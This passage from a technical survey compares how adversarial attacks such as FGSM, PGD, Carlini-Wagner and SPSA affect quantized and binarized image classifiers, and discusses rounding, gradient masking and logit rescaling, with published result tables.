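The full search is slow on large images. Rony and colleagues needed over 35 hours on one graphics card to attack 1,000 ImageNet images using nine searches of up to 10,000 iterations, even though the attack stopped early when it no longer improved. DDN with 100 iterations took under 10 minutes and found smaller changes. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) introduced another attack that avoids the search for c and works with several distance measures.

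These newer attacks outperform Carlini-Wagner when computation is limited. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and had to shorten the Carlini-Wagner search to fit. DDN ranked first for L2 distance on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while Carlini-Wagner was not in the top five. The limit puts a slow attack at a disadvantage, but neither quantization study in the table of settings allowed more passes. A tester can run both DDN and Carlini-Wagner and keep the smaller distance for each image.

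The software also matters. Cinà and colleagues found one implementation of the Carlini-Wagner attack that computes the gradients of the two logits separately, so every iteration needs two backward passes. For another attack, Auto-PGD, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that a score for closeness to the best known result was 90.9% with one library and 26% with another. A report should therefore name the library and its version along with the number of searches and iterations.

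### Rounding the finished image

The attack treats pixel values as continuous, so the attacker has to round the result to save it as an ordinary 8-bit image. The changes can be so small that rounding undoes them.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, the Carlini-Wagner attack on the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model had an average L2 distance of 0.111. That is a typical change of 0.002 per value, or about half a pixel level, and rounding to whole levels erases any change smaller than half a level. The largest change in each image averaged 0.014, or 3.6 levels, so some changes would remain, but many would disappear and others would grow. If the rounding errors were spread evenly between minus half a level and plus half a level, their L2 distance would be 0.063, more than half that of the attack.

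Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects the result of larger attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method at a limit of 0.1, which moves every value by about 25 levels. Their own attack is more vulnerable because its changes are smaller and because, with κ = 0, it stops just past the boundary, where a small error is enough to bring the image back. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that the Carlini-Wagner attack failed more often when the finished images had to have whole pixel levels.

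Carlini and Wagner round every value to the nearest level. If the attack no longer works, they repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time by whole levels. In the four-pixel example, suppose the attack stops slightly past the boundary, with a margin of −0.001. In pixel levels, the image is about (117.2, 119.9, 109.6, 112.3). Rounding gives (117, 120, 110, 112) and returns the margin to exactly 0, a tie. Lowering the first pixel by one level, to 116, brings the margin to −0.008, and the model mislabels the image again. The L2 distance is now 0.224 instead of 0.221. Carlini and Wagner report that this repair never failed, and counted an attack as successful only if it worked after rounding.

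Later work built the rounding into the attack. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) focused on the gap between real-valued and whole-level adversarial images. DDN can round the image in every iteration, which lets later iterations correct for the effect, and Rony and colleagues used this option for their results. Other methods round more carefully after the attack finishes. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats the choice between rounding up and rounding down as an optimization problem over the whole image, and *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient of the loss to choose the rounding direction for each value.

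When a tester compares models at different precisions, rounding the adversarial images affects some models more than others. It weakens the attack most on the least robust model, where the attack needs the smallest changes. Without a repair step, that model could gain the most adversarial accuracy from rounding and look more robust than it is. The tester should round and repair the images for every model, run each model again on the saved files, and use those files to measure the distances.

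## What the three attacks report from 1 to 16 bits

Published results conflict on whether lower precision makes a classifier easier or harder to fool. In one CIFAR-10 test of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a network with 1-bit activations kept 66% accuracy, while its 32-bit counterpart kept 12%. In another, at almost the same L-infinity limit, a network with 1-bit activations kept 9% and its 32-bit counterpart kept 39%. The choice of attack, the size of the perturbation and the training method affect the results at least as much as the number of bits.

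### One to four bits on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Bernhard and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with ten digit classes. FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM) could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, while the Carlini-Wagner attack had no such limit. The table shows percent accuracy for models with rounded weights and activations, with the average L2 distance of successful Carlini-Wagner attacks in brackets.

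| Bits | CIFAR-10: clean | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | SVHN: clean | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 89 | 12 | 7 | 3 (0.58) | 96 | 29 | 5 | 2 (0.64) |
| 4 | 88 | 18 | 6 | 5 (0.60) | 95 | 40 | 10 | 2 (0.68) |
| 3 | 88 | 17 | 11 | 9 (0.55) | 95 | 37 | 11 | 2 (0.66) |
| 2 | 87 | 19 | 6 | 6 (0.60) | 95 | 39 | 11 | 3 (0.67) |
| 1 | 79 | 66 | 66 | 11 (0.78) | 89 | 78 | 79 | 6 (1.02) |

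Between 2 and 4 bits, BIM and Carlini-Wagner work nearly as well as at 32 bits, and FGSM works slightly less well. The fully binarized models look far more robust only against FGSM and BIM. Their clean accuracy is lower, so the raw scores slightly understate the gap in robustness. The binarized CIFAR-10 model kept 84% of its clean accuracy under FGSM, compared with 13% for the 32-bit model. Under Carlini-Wagner, it kept 14%, compared with 3% for the 32-bit model.

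BIM took 100 steps and recomputed the gradient before each, yet it fooled the binarized models no more often than a single FGSM step did, probably because it was following a poor gradient. A gradient-free attack that kept pixel changes within the 0.03 limit cut the binarized CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 16%, so most images have adversarial examples within that limit. The Carlini-Wagner result alone doesn't prove that the gradient was poor, because the largest pixel change in its successful attacks on the same model averaged 0.08, well above the limit.

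The binarized models also needed larger Carlini-Wagner changes, by about a third on CIFAR-10 and 60% on SVHN. Some of this increase may be real robustness, but Bernhard and colleagues suspect that a binarized model's loss is hard to optimize, so their short searches may have stopped further from the decision boundary on these models.

### Rounding only the weights

The resistance to FGSM and BIM disappears when the activations stay in floating point. When only the weights were quantized to 1 bit, the CIFAR-10 model scored 11% under FGSM, 7% under BIM and 5% under Carlini-Wagner, with an average distance of 0.57. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that weight-only quantization has no effect on robustness.

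Accuracy under FGSM rose at 2, 3 and 4 bits, from 12% to 18% or 19% on CIFAR-10 and from 29% to between 38% and 40% on SVHN. Rounding the activations as well made almost no further difference at these bit-widths. The rise was about the same at all three bit-widths and absent at 1 bit. The 1-bit model used a different training method from the other three, which used DoReFa, so the training method is a more likely cause than the precision.

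Rounding the weights can still change which images are vulnerable, even if the total barely changes. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) compared the decisions of trained classifiers before and after their weights were rounded. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 6 bits lowered accuracy by 0.29 percentage points but changed 5.3% of the decisions on test images, and 24.5% of the decisions on images close to a boundary between two classes.

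To a first approximation, rounding moves the boundary by the change in the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient. For the earlier four-pixel classifier, that length is √10, or 3.16. If rounding lowered the margin from 0.7 to 0.6, the boundary would move 0.032 closer to the image, and the smallest successful L2 change would fall from 0.221 to 0.190. In other cases, the boundary would move farther from the image. Kiselev ran no attacks, but these shifts are a good reason to compare models image by image.

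### The 16-bit model as a control

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* covers a wider range of bit-widths and uses the DoReFa method throughout. It tests two models with rounded weights and activations: ResNet20, a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, and a small network for MNIST. The FGSM limit was 0.05 for ResNet20 and 0.25 for the MNIST network. The table gives accuracies as percentages of the images that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

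| Bits | ResNet20: FGSM accuracy | Carlini-Wagner L2 distance | MNIST: FGSM accuracy | Carlini-Wagner accuracy | Carlini-Wagner L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.9 | 0.111 | 33.7 | 3.7 | 3.66 |
| 16 | 36.7 | 0.112 | 48.0 | 10.6 | 3.07 |
| 12 | 30.8 | 0.102 | 49.3 | 16.3 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 29.9 | 0.155 | 67.8 | 19.0 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 29.2 | 0.249 | 71.5 | 14.8 | 3.18 |
| 2 | 20.6 | 0.360 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 5.05 |
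| 1 | 13.7 | 0.822 | 84.5 | 52.6 | 5.22 |

On ResNet20, Carlini-Wagner fooled the model on practically every image at every bit-width, so only the distances are informative.

On ResNet20, the quantized models' gain in FGSM score was largest at 16 bits and smallest at 1. The paper attributes the gain to activation rounding, which makes the gradient less useful. If that were the main cause, the gain should be largest at 1 bit and almost absent at 16.

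The 16-bit model makes more sense as a second baseline. Its lead over the 32-bit model probably comes from the clipping and weight scaling in the DoReFa recipe or from chance differences between training runs, since its rounding is too fine to explain the gap. The 1-bit model is 23 points less accurate than the 16-bit model under FGSM, so coarser rounding seems to make ResNet20 easier to fool with this attack.

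Even the 36.7% accuracy is partly due to FGSM missing adversarial examples. At 16 bits, the largest pixel change in each Carlini-Wagner image averaged 0.013. If more than 26% of the images had needed a change above 0.05, that average would have been higher. The model's true accuracy at a limit of 0.05 therefore can't be much above 26%, and is probably far lower, which means FGSM missed adversarial examples on at least a tenth of the images.

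The Carlini-Wagner distances are almost the same at 12, 16 and 32 bits, so the DoReFa recipe doesn't seem to affect them. The distances increase as precision drops from 8 bits, and at 1 bit the distance is seven times the baseline. Rounding probably causes this increase, but the short searches and the required lead of 5 logits may exaggerate it. Even a distance of 0.822 means a typical change of less than four pixel levels out of 255 per value.

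### The opposite trend on MNIST

On MNIST, accuracy under FGSM rises as the number of bits falls, and the 1-bit model scores 51 points higher than the 32-bit model. With the 16-bit model again as the control, the recipe accounts for 14 of those points and rounding for up to 37.

Carlini-Wagner failed on more than half of the MNIST images at 1 and 2 bits. The attack doesn't limit the size of the change, so in principle it could turn any digit into another. Its failures must therefore come from its search for a change that works. A gradient-free attack in the same study fooled both models on every image.

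Claims that binarization protects a network also first came from experiments on MNIST. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* cites *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) as evidence that binarization gives some defence against iterative gradient attacks. Bernhard and colleagues object that the evidence came only from MNIST and from networks that round at random. Random rounding changes the gradient from one step to the next, which can hamper an attack without making the network more robust. *Defensive Quantization* points out that random rounding would also require a random number generator on the chip.

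*On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* reports gains without random rounding. The experiment rounded only the weights of a network with 100 hidden units and applied FGSM at limits from 0 to 0.5. The results are averages over five training runs, so they are less sensitive to chance than most in this field. Precision made almost no difference at a limit of 0.01. Below that limit, more bits helped, which the paper attributes to precise weights allowing tighter boundaries between similar digits. Above it, fewer bits helped, supposedly because coarse weights leave the boundaries further from most images.

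The paper supports the second explanation with a geometric model. The model divides the space of possible images into equal cells that shrink as the number of weight bits grows. For q bits and n pixel values, the average L2 distance from an image to the nearest boundary is then about

1 / (2^(q + 1/2) · n^(3/2))

Under the formula, each extra bit halves this distance. For MNIST, with n = 784, the formula gives 0.000016 at 1 bit. This figure is meant as a worst case, but successful Carlini-Wagner changes on MNIST have L2 distances of several units. The formula also predicts an eightfold fall from 1 bit to 4, but in Bernhard and colleagues' models of CIFAR-10 photographs, with only the weights quantized, the distance rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.62.

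The MNIST gain may therefore depend on the simple images, the small network or the one-step attack. Low precision also didn't suit every simple task. When the same researchers trained networks to separate two interleaved spirals, those with very few weight bits had close to chance accuracy even without an attack.

### How rounding can amplify a perturbation

*Defensive Quantization* makes the strongest case that rounding harms robustness. It rounds only the activations, which are limited to between 0 and 6, and attacks the whole CIFAR-10 test set using FGSM with a limit of 8 pixel levels. A 28-layer Wide ResNet lost 0.1 points of accuracy on clean images at 5 bits but 9.1 points under attack. VGG-16, an older design without shortcuts between layers, lost 25.3 points under attack.

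The paper's explanation is that rounding removes small changes to an activation and enlarges bigger ones. With 3 bits and a range of 0 to 6, the steps are 0.857 wide, and an activation of 1.0 rounds to 0.857. If an attack raises the activation to 1.2, it still rounds to 0.857, so the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 1.3, it rounds to 1.714, so a change of 0.3 becomes a change of 0.857.

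Whether rounding reduces or increases the L2 distance between clean and attacked activations depends on where the activations lie relative to the rounding thresholds. If they were spread evenly, a change δ smaller than the step s would cross a threshold with probability δ/s and become s, and would otherwise disappear. The average change would still be δ, but the average squared change would rise from δ² to δs. So rounding can reduce the distance only if the activations tend to lie away from the thresholds.

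The researchers measured this distance after the first layer of the Wide ResNet for 128 images, with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding reduced the distance at perturbation limits up to about 3 pixel levels and increased it above that. Even a small perturbation can grow large enough for rounding to make it worse, because each layer may stretch it. Ten layers that each stretched it by a factor of 1.5 would make it 58 times as large. The researchers call this error amplification, and in their VGG-16 network it was more severe with fewer bits.

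Rounding the weights introduces its own error. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) takes the difference between a layer's rounded and original weights and measures the error as the largest factor by which that difference can stretch an input. If that factor is 0.1, rounding shifts the layer's output by at most a tenth of the input's length. The measure needs no test images, but it gives only an upper bound on the error.

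### Defensive quantization

The proposed remedy limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Training adds a penalty to the loss for every weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when W preserves the length of every input, and the constant β sets the penalty's weight. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the Wide ResNet with ordinary training and with defensive quantization at β = 0.001.

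| Activation bits | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: FGSM | Defensive: clean | Defensive: FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.8 | 39.3 | 95.9 | 49.1 |
| 5 | 94.7 | 30.2 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| 4 | 93.9 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 49.8 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 8.5 | 95.6 | 50.4 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 95.8 | 51.3 |

The penalty removes the loss from rounding and even restores the 1-bit model's clean accuracy. It also accounts for most of the gain under attack. The best quantized model scores 12.5 points higher than the ordinary 32-bit network, but adding the penalty alone to the 32-bit network gains 9.8 points.

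Much of this robustness disappears under projected gradient descent (PGD), which is similar to BIM but usually starts from a random point. At a limit of 8 levels, a 1-bit network with a slightly stronger penalty scored 53% under FGSM and 4% under PGD, compared with 39% and 1% for the ordinary network. The PGD attack took only 10 steps of one level each, so a longer attack might have removed the remaining robustness. Defensive quantization seems better at repairing the damage from rounding than at defending against a strong attack.

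### The same binarization method with the opposite result

In *ARBiBench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared a 32-bit ResNet18 with seven binarized versions. They report the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps under attack, so lower clean accuracy doesn't in itself reduce its score. They limited Carlini-Wagner by counting only changes with an L2 distance of up to 0.5, and limited FGSM and PGD to changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for the 32-bit model and four of the binarization methods.

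| Model | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 56.7 | 7.9 | 34.1 |
| XNOR++ | 43.6 | 4.6 | 24.9 |
| BNN | 37.7 | 2.8 | 21.4 |
| DoReFa | 30.4 | 1.0 | 19.2 |
| ReCU | 14.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

At these limits, all seven binarized networks were less robust than the 32-bit one under all three attacks. ReCU, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the state of the art in binarization, was the least robust, so progress in clean accuracy had not made binarized networks more robust.

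The BNN result is hard to reconcile with that of Bernhard and colleagues, who used the method of the same name on the same dataset with the same limit. Their binarized network kept 84% of its clean accuracy under both FGSM and BIM, compared with 38% under FGSM and 3% under PGD here. The difference in architecture is one plausible reason. The ResNet18 used here has shortcuts that carry gradients past its layers, while the earlier network sends everything through the rounded activations. The small BIM steps may also have contributed. If these explanations are right, the 66% reflects how FGSM and BIM perform against one particular network and is weak evidence about binarized classifiers in general.

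### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, lower-precision networks usually withstand attacks better. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, direct attacks on ImageNet models ranked binarized and 32-bit networks in the opposite order from CIFAR-10. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a similar trend at 2 to 8 bits in *RobustMQ*. They tested four architectures with three quantization methods and started each quantized model from the same trained 32-bit network. This removed one source of difference, although the quantized models still had extra training. Twelve of the 48 quantized models, most of them at 2 bits, failed to train properly, so the comparison covers only the other 36.

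The table shows their results as percentages for the 50-layer network ResNet50, quantized with LSQ, a method that learns the step sizes during training. The last column counts an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack in the benchmark at its smallest limit. These attacks include AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, and PGD with other distance measures.

| Bits | Clean | FGSM | PGD | All attacks |
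|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76.6 | 45.6 | 25.3 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 77.5 | 49.0 | 28.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 77.4 | 50.8 | 30.9 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 77.0 | 55.2 | 37.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 11.1 |

The ranking is the same in all three attack columns, but the 2-bit model leads by 23 points under PGD and by only 8 under all attacks together. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by at most half a level, which is too small a change to store in an 8-bit photograph. At the larger limits, accuracy fell almost to zero at every bit-width.

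The quantization method can matter more than the precision. On MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, the 32-bit model had 24.5% accuracy under FGSM, while the 8-bit models had 35.9% with the LSQ quantization method and 26.9% with PACT. LSQ's 11-point gain is unlikely to come from rounding alone. For the two ResNets, 8-bit accuracy under FGSM and PGD stayed within 5 points of the baseline regardless of method. Huckelberry and colleagues cite a study in which 8-bit models on real devices resisted some attacks better than their originals.

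More recent results also depend on the size of the perturbation. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) attacked ImageNet versions of ResNet-34 with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. The 2-bit and 4-bit models kept more accuracy than the 32-bit model at small perturbation limits, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the limit grew.

This fits the idea that rounding removes small changes and enlarges big ones, and it could explain part of the dispute. Low-precision models did better against the half-level attacks on ImageNet, while high-precision models usually did better against attacks of about 8 levels or more on CIFAR-10. But these tests also used different images, networks and training, and the small MNIST network showed the reverse, with low precision helping only above 2.5 levels. A better test would run a strong attack on one set of models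 at limits from half a level to 16 levels.

There is less evidence for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with attention. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) found four models of one architecture fairly stable at 8 and 6 bits. At 4 bits, the most accurate of them lost over 17 points of clean accuracy while another lost very little, so the training procedure probably made the difference. The study didn't use evasion attacks, but a tester comparing these models at 4 bits would start from very different clean accuracies. Guesmi and colleagues tested two transformers at 8 bits, but only with visible patches placed on the image, which still succeeded about 60% of the time.

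### Quantized models trained against attacks

Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, affects robustness far more than precision does. In an appendix, *Defensive Quantization* compares 32-bit and 2-bit versions of ResNet-18 after training with PGD on CIFAR-10. The 32-bit model's accuracy fell from 83.5% on clean images to 50.5% under PGD, and the 2-bit model's fell from 79.0% to 48.9%. Both kept about 60% of their clean accuracy, so rounding to 2 bits made almost no difference to robustness.

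Defensive quantization still helped a little when combined with adversarial training. With perturbations limited to 8 levels, an ordinary network scored 1% under PGD and a PGD-trained Wide ResNet scored 44%. Adding the penalty and 1-bit activations to the PGD-trained network raised its score to 50%.

Guesmi and colleagues compared two ways of quantizing, with and without adversarial training, under a 20-step PGD attack:

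| Model | Clean | Limit 0.015 | Limit 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 79.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Rounded after training | 71.8 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| Trained with rounding | 74.9 | 58.6 | 52.6 |
| 32-bit, adversarially trained | 78.3 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| Rounded after adversarial training | 65.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| Adversarially trained with rounding | 71.8 | 69.3 | 68.6 |

Without adversarial training, the network rounded after training gained 5 points over the 32-bit model at a limit of 0.03, while the network trained with rounding gained 49. Rounding alone can't explain this difference. Guesmi and colleagues argue that a network can adapt to rounding during training, but an undefended network that keeps over half its accuracy at this limit is more likely to have gradients that mislead the attack.

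The adversarially trained scores also look too high. The 32-bit model lost under 4 points at a limit of 0.03, while the PGD-trained ResNet-18 above lost 33. The attack was probably too weak to measure how robust these models are. Still, quantization lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy in the table, with or without an attack, and the drop was smaller when the rounding was part of training.

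### Results by attack, bit-width and rounding

The table below gives accuracy under attack in percent, except where it gives a distance. The rows differ in their networks, limits and attack settings, so each quantized result can be compared only with the 32-bit result beside it. The scores from Zhao and colleagues are shares of clean accuracy.

| Attack | Source and data | Rounded | Bits | 32-bit result | Quantized result |
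|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Bernhard and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| FGSM | same | weights | 2 to 4 | 12 | 18 to 19 |
| FGSM | same | weights and activations | 1 | 12 | 66 |
| FGSM | same | weights and activations | 2 to 4 | 12 | 17 to 19 |
| FGSM | *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, CIFAR-10 | weights and activations | 1, 8, 16 | 11.9 | 13.7, 29.9, 36.7 |
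| FGSM | same, MNIST | weights and activations | 1, 8, 16 | 33.7 | 84.5, 67.8, 48.0 |
| FGSM | *Defensive Quantization*, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | activations | 1 to 5 | 39.3 | 8.5 to 30.2 |
| FGSM | Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | weights and activations | 1 | 56.7 | 14.5 to 43.6 |
| FGSM | Xiao and colleagues, ImageNet, ResNet50 with LSQ | weights and activations | 2, 8 | 45.6 | 60.1, 49.0 |
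| BIM | Bernhard and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1 to 4 | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| BIM | same | weights and activations | 1 | 7 | 66 |
| BIM | same | weights and activations | 2 to 4 | 7 | 6 to 11 |
| PGD | Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | weights and activations | 1 | 7.9 | 0.0 to 4.6 |
| PGD | Xiao and colleagues, ImageNet, ResNet50 with LSQ | weights and activations | 2, 8 | 25.3 | 48.3, 28.0 |
| PGD | *Defensive Quantization*, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | activations | 2 | 50.5 | 48.9 |
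| Carlini-Wagner | Bernhard and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1 to 4 | 3 | 5 to 6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | same | weights and activations | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 distance | *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, CIFAR-10 | weights and activations | 1, 8, 16 | 0.111 | 0.822, 0.155, 0.112 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 up to 0.5 | Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | weights and activations | 1 | 34.1 | 6.6 to 24.9 |

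## Telling robustness from misleading gradients

A model may withstand the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM) because it has few adversarial examples within the perturbation limit. Or it may have many that the attacks miss because its gradients point in the wrong direction. Researchers call this second case gradient masking.

The fully binarized CIFAR-10 model of Bernhard and colleagues probably has misleading gradients, since it kept 66% accuracy under BIM but only 11% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two attacks differ in their loss, steps and limits. A tester needs checks that vary fewer of these at a time.

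### Slopes lost to rounding

Rounding has no useful slope, so an attack on a model with rounded activations has to use the straight-through estimator. The estimator treats the slope as 1, which is only a guess about the effect of a larger change.

The estimated gradient can send an attack in the wrong direction. Suppose one pixel value feeds two 2-bit activations, currently 0.35 and 0.52, and each rises by as much as the pixel value does. The margin falls by 3 for each unit of the first rounded activation and rises by 2 for each unit of the second. The estimated slope of the margin is −3 + 2 = −1, so an attack with a limit of 0.03 raises the pixel value by 0.03. The activations become 0.38 and 0.55, which still round to 0.333 and 0.667, so the margin stays the same. Lowering the pixel value by 0.03 would have lowered the second activation to 0.49, which rounds to 0.333, and cut the margin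 by 0.67.

The estimate should improve with more bits. At 8 bits, a change of 0.03 in an activation crosses seven or eight thresholds, so the staircase stays close to a straight line. *AERIAL* (2026) compared the input gradients of a 32-bit classifier of brain-wave recordings and an 8-bit one trained with rounding. The cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.998, so they pointed in almost the same direction.

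### Slopes lost to large logits

The cross-entropy loss can hide a gradient even when no activation is rounded. In a two-class model with a margin of 20, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 in a billion. The true class's probability is 1 minus that, but 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 60 billionths apart, so the computer stores it as exactly 1.

The error signal for the true class is its probability minus 1, which is now zero, while the wrong class keeps its error signal of 2 billionths. FGSM and BIM use only the gradient's signs, so its small size doesn't affect them, but the missing true-class term can flip a sign. Suppose that raising a pixel value lowers the true logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong logit at a rate of 1. The margin falls, so the attack should raise the value. Without the true-class term, the computed gradient reflects only the falling wrong logit, so the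 attack lowers the value.

At margins above about 100, the whole gradient becomes zero, as it did under defensive distillation.

Dividing all logits by 10 before softmax reduces a margin of 20 to 2. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.12, and both halves of the error signal are usable again. The predicted labels stay the same because the logits keep their order. The Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't need this rescaling because it uses the logits directly.

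Binarized weights can produce large logits. A last layer that sums 512 activations with weights of +1 and −1 can output values in the hundreds. Gupta and Ajanthan looked for vanished gradients in ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, using 500 correctly classified images. If all 3,072 components of an image's gradient are nonzero, the vector of their signs has an L2 norm of 55.4. In the network with 1-bit weights, the average norm was 43.9. Assuming that each image's components either all vanish or all stay nonzero, this average implies that the gradient was exactly zero on about a fifth of the images.

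### Attacks with rescaled logits

Gupta and Ajanthan multiply the logits by a positive number β before softmax, which is called temperature scaling, and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. They compared FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) with and without this scaling, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels. PGD took 20 steps of 2 levels from one random start. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

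| Rounded to 1 bit | Network | FGSM | Scaled FGSM | PGD | Scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (32-bit) | ResNet-18 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| nothing (32-bit) | VGG-16 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| weights | ResNet-18 | 40.5 | 3.5 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| weights | VGG-16 | 57.6 | 4.0 | 47.3 | 0.0 |
| weights and activations | ResNet-18 | 40.8 | 19.5 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| weights and activations | VGG-16 | 79.9 | 16.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |

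Scaled PGD left less than 0.5% accuracy on all nine binarized CIFAR-10 networks tested. The perturbation limit and number of steps stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that apparent robustness at 1 bit can come entirely from poor gradients. It also suggests that the straight-through estimator gave good enough gradients on these networks once the logits were smaller.

Under ordinary PGD, the fully binarized VGG-16, which has no shortcuts between layers, kept 78% accuracy, while the fully binarized ResNet-18, which has them, kept 9%. This difference also helps explain why the binarized network of Bernhard and colleagues resisted BIM and the binarized ResNet18 of Zhao and colleagues was easy to fool.

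Results also conflict for networks with 1-bit weights and unrounded activations. Bernhard and colleagues found them no harder to attack than the 32-bit model, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan found strong gradient masking. Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer, while Bernhard and colleagues kept the last layer at full precision and found that the variance of the logits barely changed. On ImageNet, however, Gupta and Ajanthan left the first and last layers unrounded, as is usual, and the masking disappeared. A binarized last layer therefore seems a likely cause of the masking.

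*On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* found that MNIST networks with ReLU units and 1-bit weights resisted FGSM. Large logits may also explain this resistance. ReLU has no upper limit, so these networks probably had the largest logits.

### Choosing the scale

β can be too small as well as too large. Consider a ten-class model with a logit of 3 for the true class, 2 for its closest rival and 0 for the other eight. The rival has a probability of 0.21 and each of the others 0.03, so the gradient mostly pushes the image towards the rival. With β = 0.1, these probabilities become 0.12 and 0.09. The attack now spreads its effort over nine wrong classes, although it needs only one.

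This probably explains why a fixed β of 0.1 made the attack weaker on networks trained to resist attacks, which tend to have small logits. On the 32-bit version, accuracy under PGD rose from 48.7% to 61.3%. A tester who uses one fixed scale for every model could therefore create a false difference between them.

Gupta and Ajanthan choose β in two ways. The faster method uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes from pixels to logits, to estimate from 100 test images how much the network stretches or shrinks a change on average. It sets β to the inverse of that factor, then lowers β further where the true class would otherwise have a probability above 0.99. For two classes and a logit margin of 20, that limit keeps β at or below 0.23. The other method tries 100 values of β for each image and picks the one at which the gradient changes fastest as the image changes. Generating one FGSM image took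 0.015 seconds without scaling, 0.016 with the first method and 0.093 with the second.

Scaling can't restore a slope that is missing from the Jacobian, so it doesn't directly repair the damage from rounded activations. Gupta and Ajanthan expect the method to work at other bit-widths, but they tested it only on 1-bit networks.

The 32-bit baseline's logits also need scaling. On a 32-bit ResNet-50, scaling cut accuracy under FGSM from 21.6% to 6.1%. If a tester scales only the quantized model's logits, the baseline will look more robust than it is.

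Scores that estimate robustness from gradients have the same weakness. One of them, CLEVER, estimates how far an image can be perturbed before an error becomes possible. For the fully binarized ResNet-18, it gave 0.72 with the original logits, about 0.3 with either of the two scaling methods and 3.16 with β = 0.01. Rescaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so the true distance was the same each time.

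### SPSA, which estimates slopes with larger steps

Misleading gradients don't affect SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) because it uses only the model's outputs. It randomly moves each pixel value up or down by a small amount and measures the margin, then measures it again with every move made in the opposite direction from the original image. The difference gives a rough estimate of the slopes. The attack averages over many random patterns to improve the estimate, then takes a step and clips the image to the limit.

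Bernhard and colleagues ran SPSA for 100 iterations in batches of 128, with random moves of 0.01 and the same 0.03 limit they used for BIM. The table gives accuracy in percent for models with rounded weights and activations.

| Bits | CIFAR-10: BIM | CIFAR-10: SPSA | SVHN: BIM | SVHN: SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
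| 1 | 66 | 16 | 79 | 40 |

SPSA also beat BIM on the 32-bit models, by 4 to 7 points, so part of the gap comes from BIM's short steps. The gaps at 1 bit are far larger, at 50 and 39 points, which suggests gradient masking.

The remaining 16% and 40% are upper limits on the models' true accuracy under attack. SPSA can also get stuck on a jagged loss surface. Scaled PGD reduced a similar network's 78% accuracy to almost zero, so a better attack would probably lower these figures further.

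A gradient-free attack can fail to reveal gradient masking. The Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps each change that helps. On Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binarized ResNet-18, it left 21.5% accuracy and ordinary PGD left 8.6%. Scaled PGD left only 0.03%, which exposed the masking, but a tester with only the first two results would conclude that the gradients were sound.

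### Why ZOO fails on rounded activations

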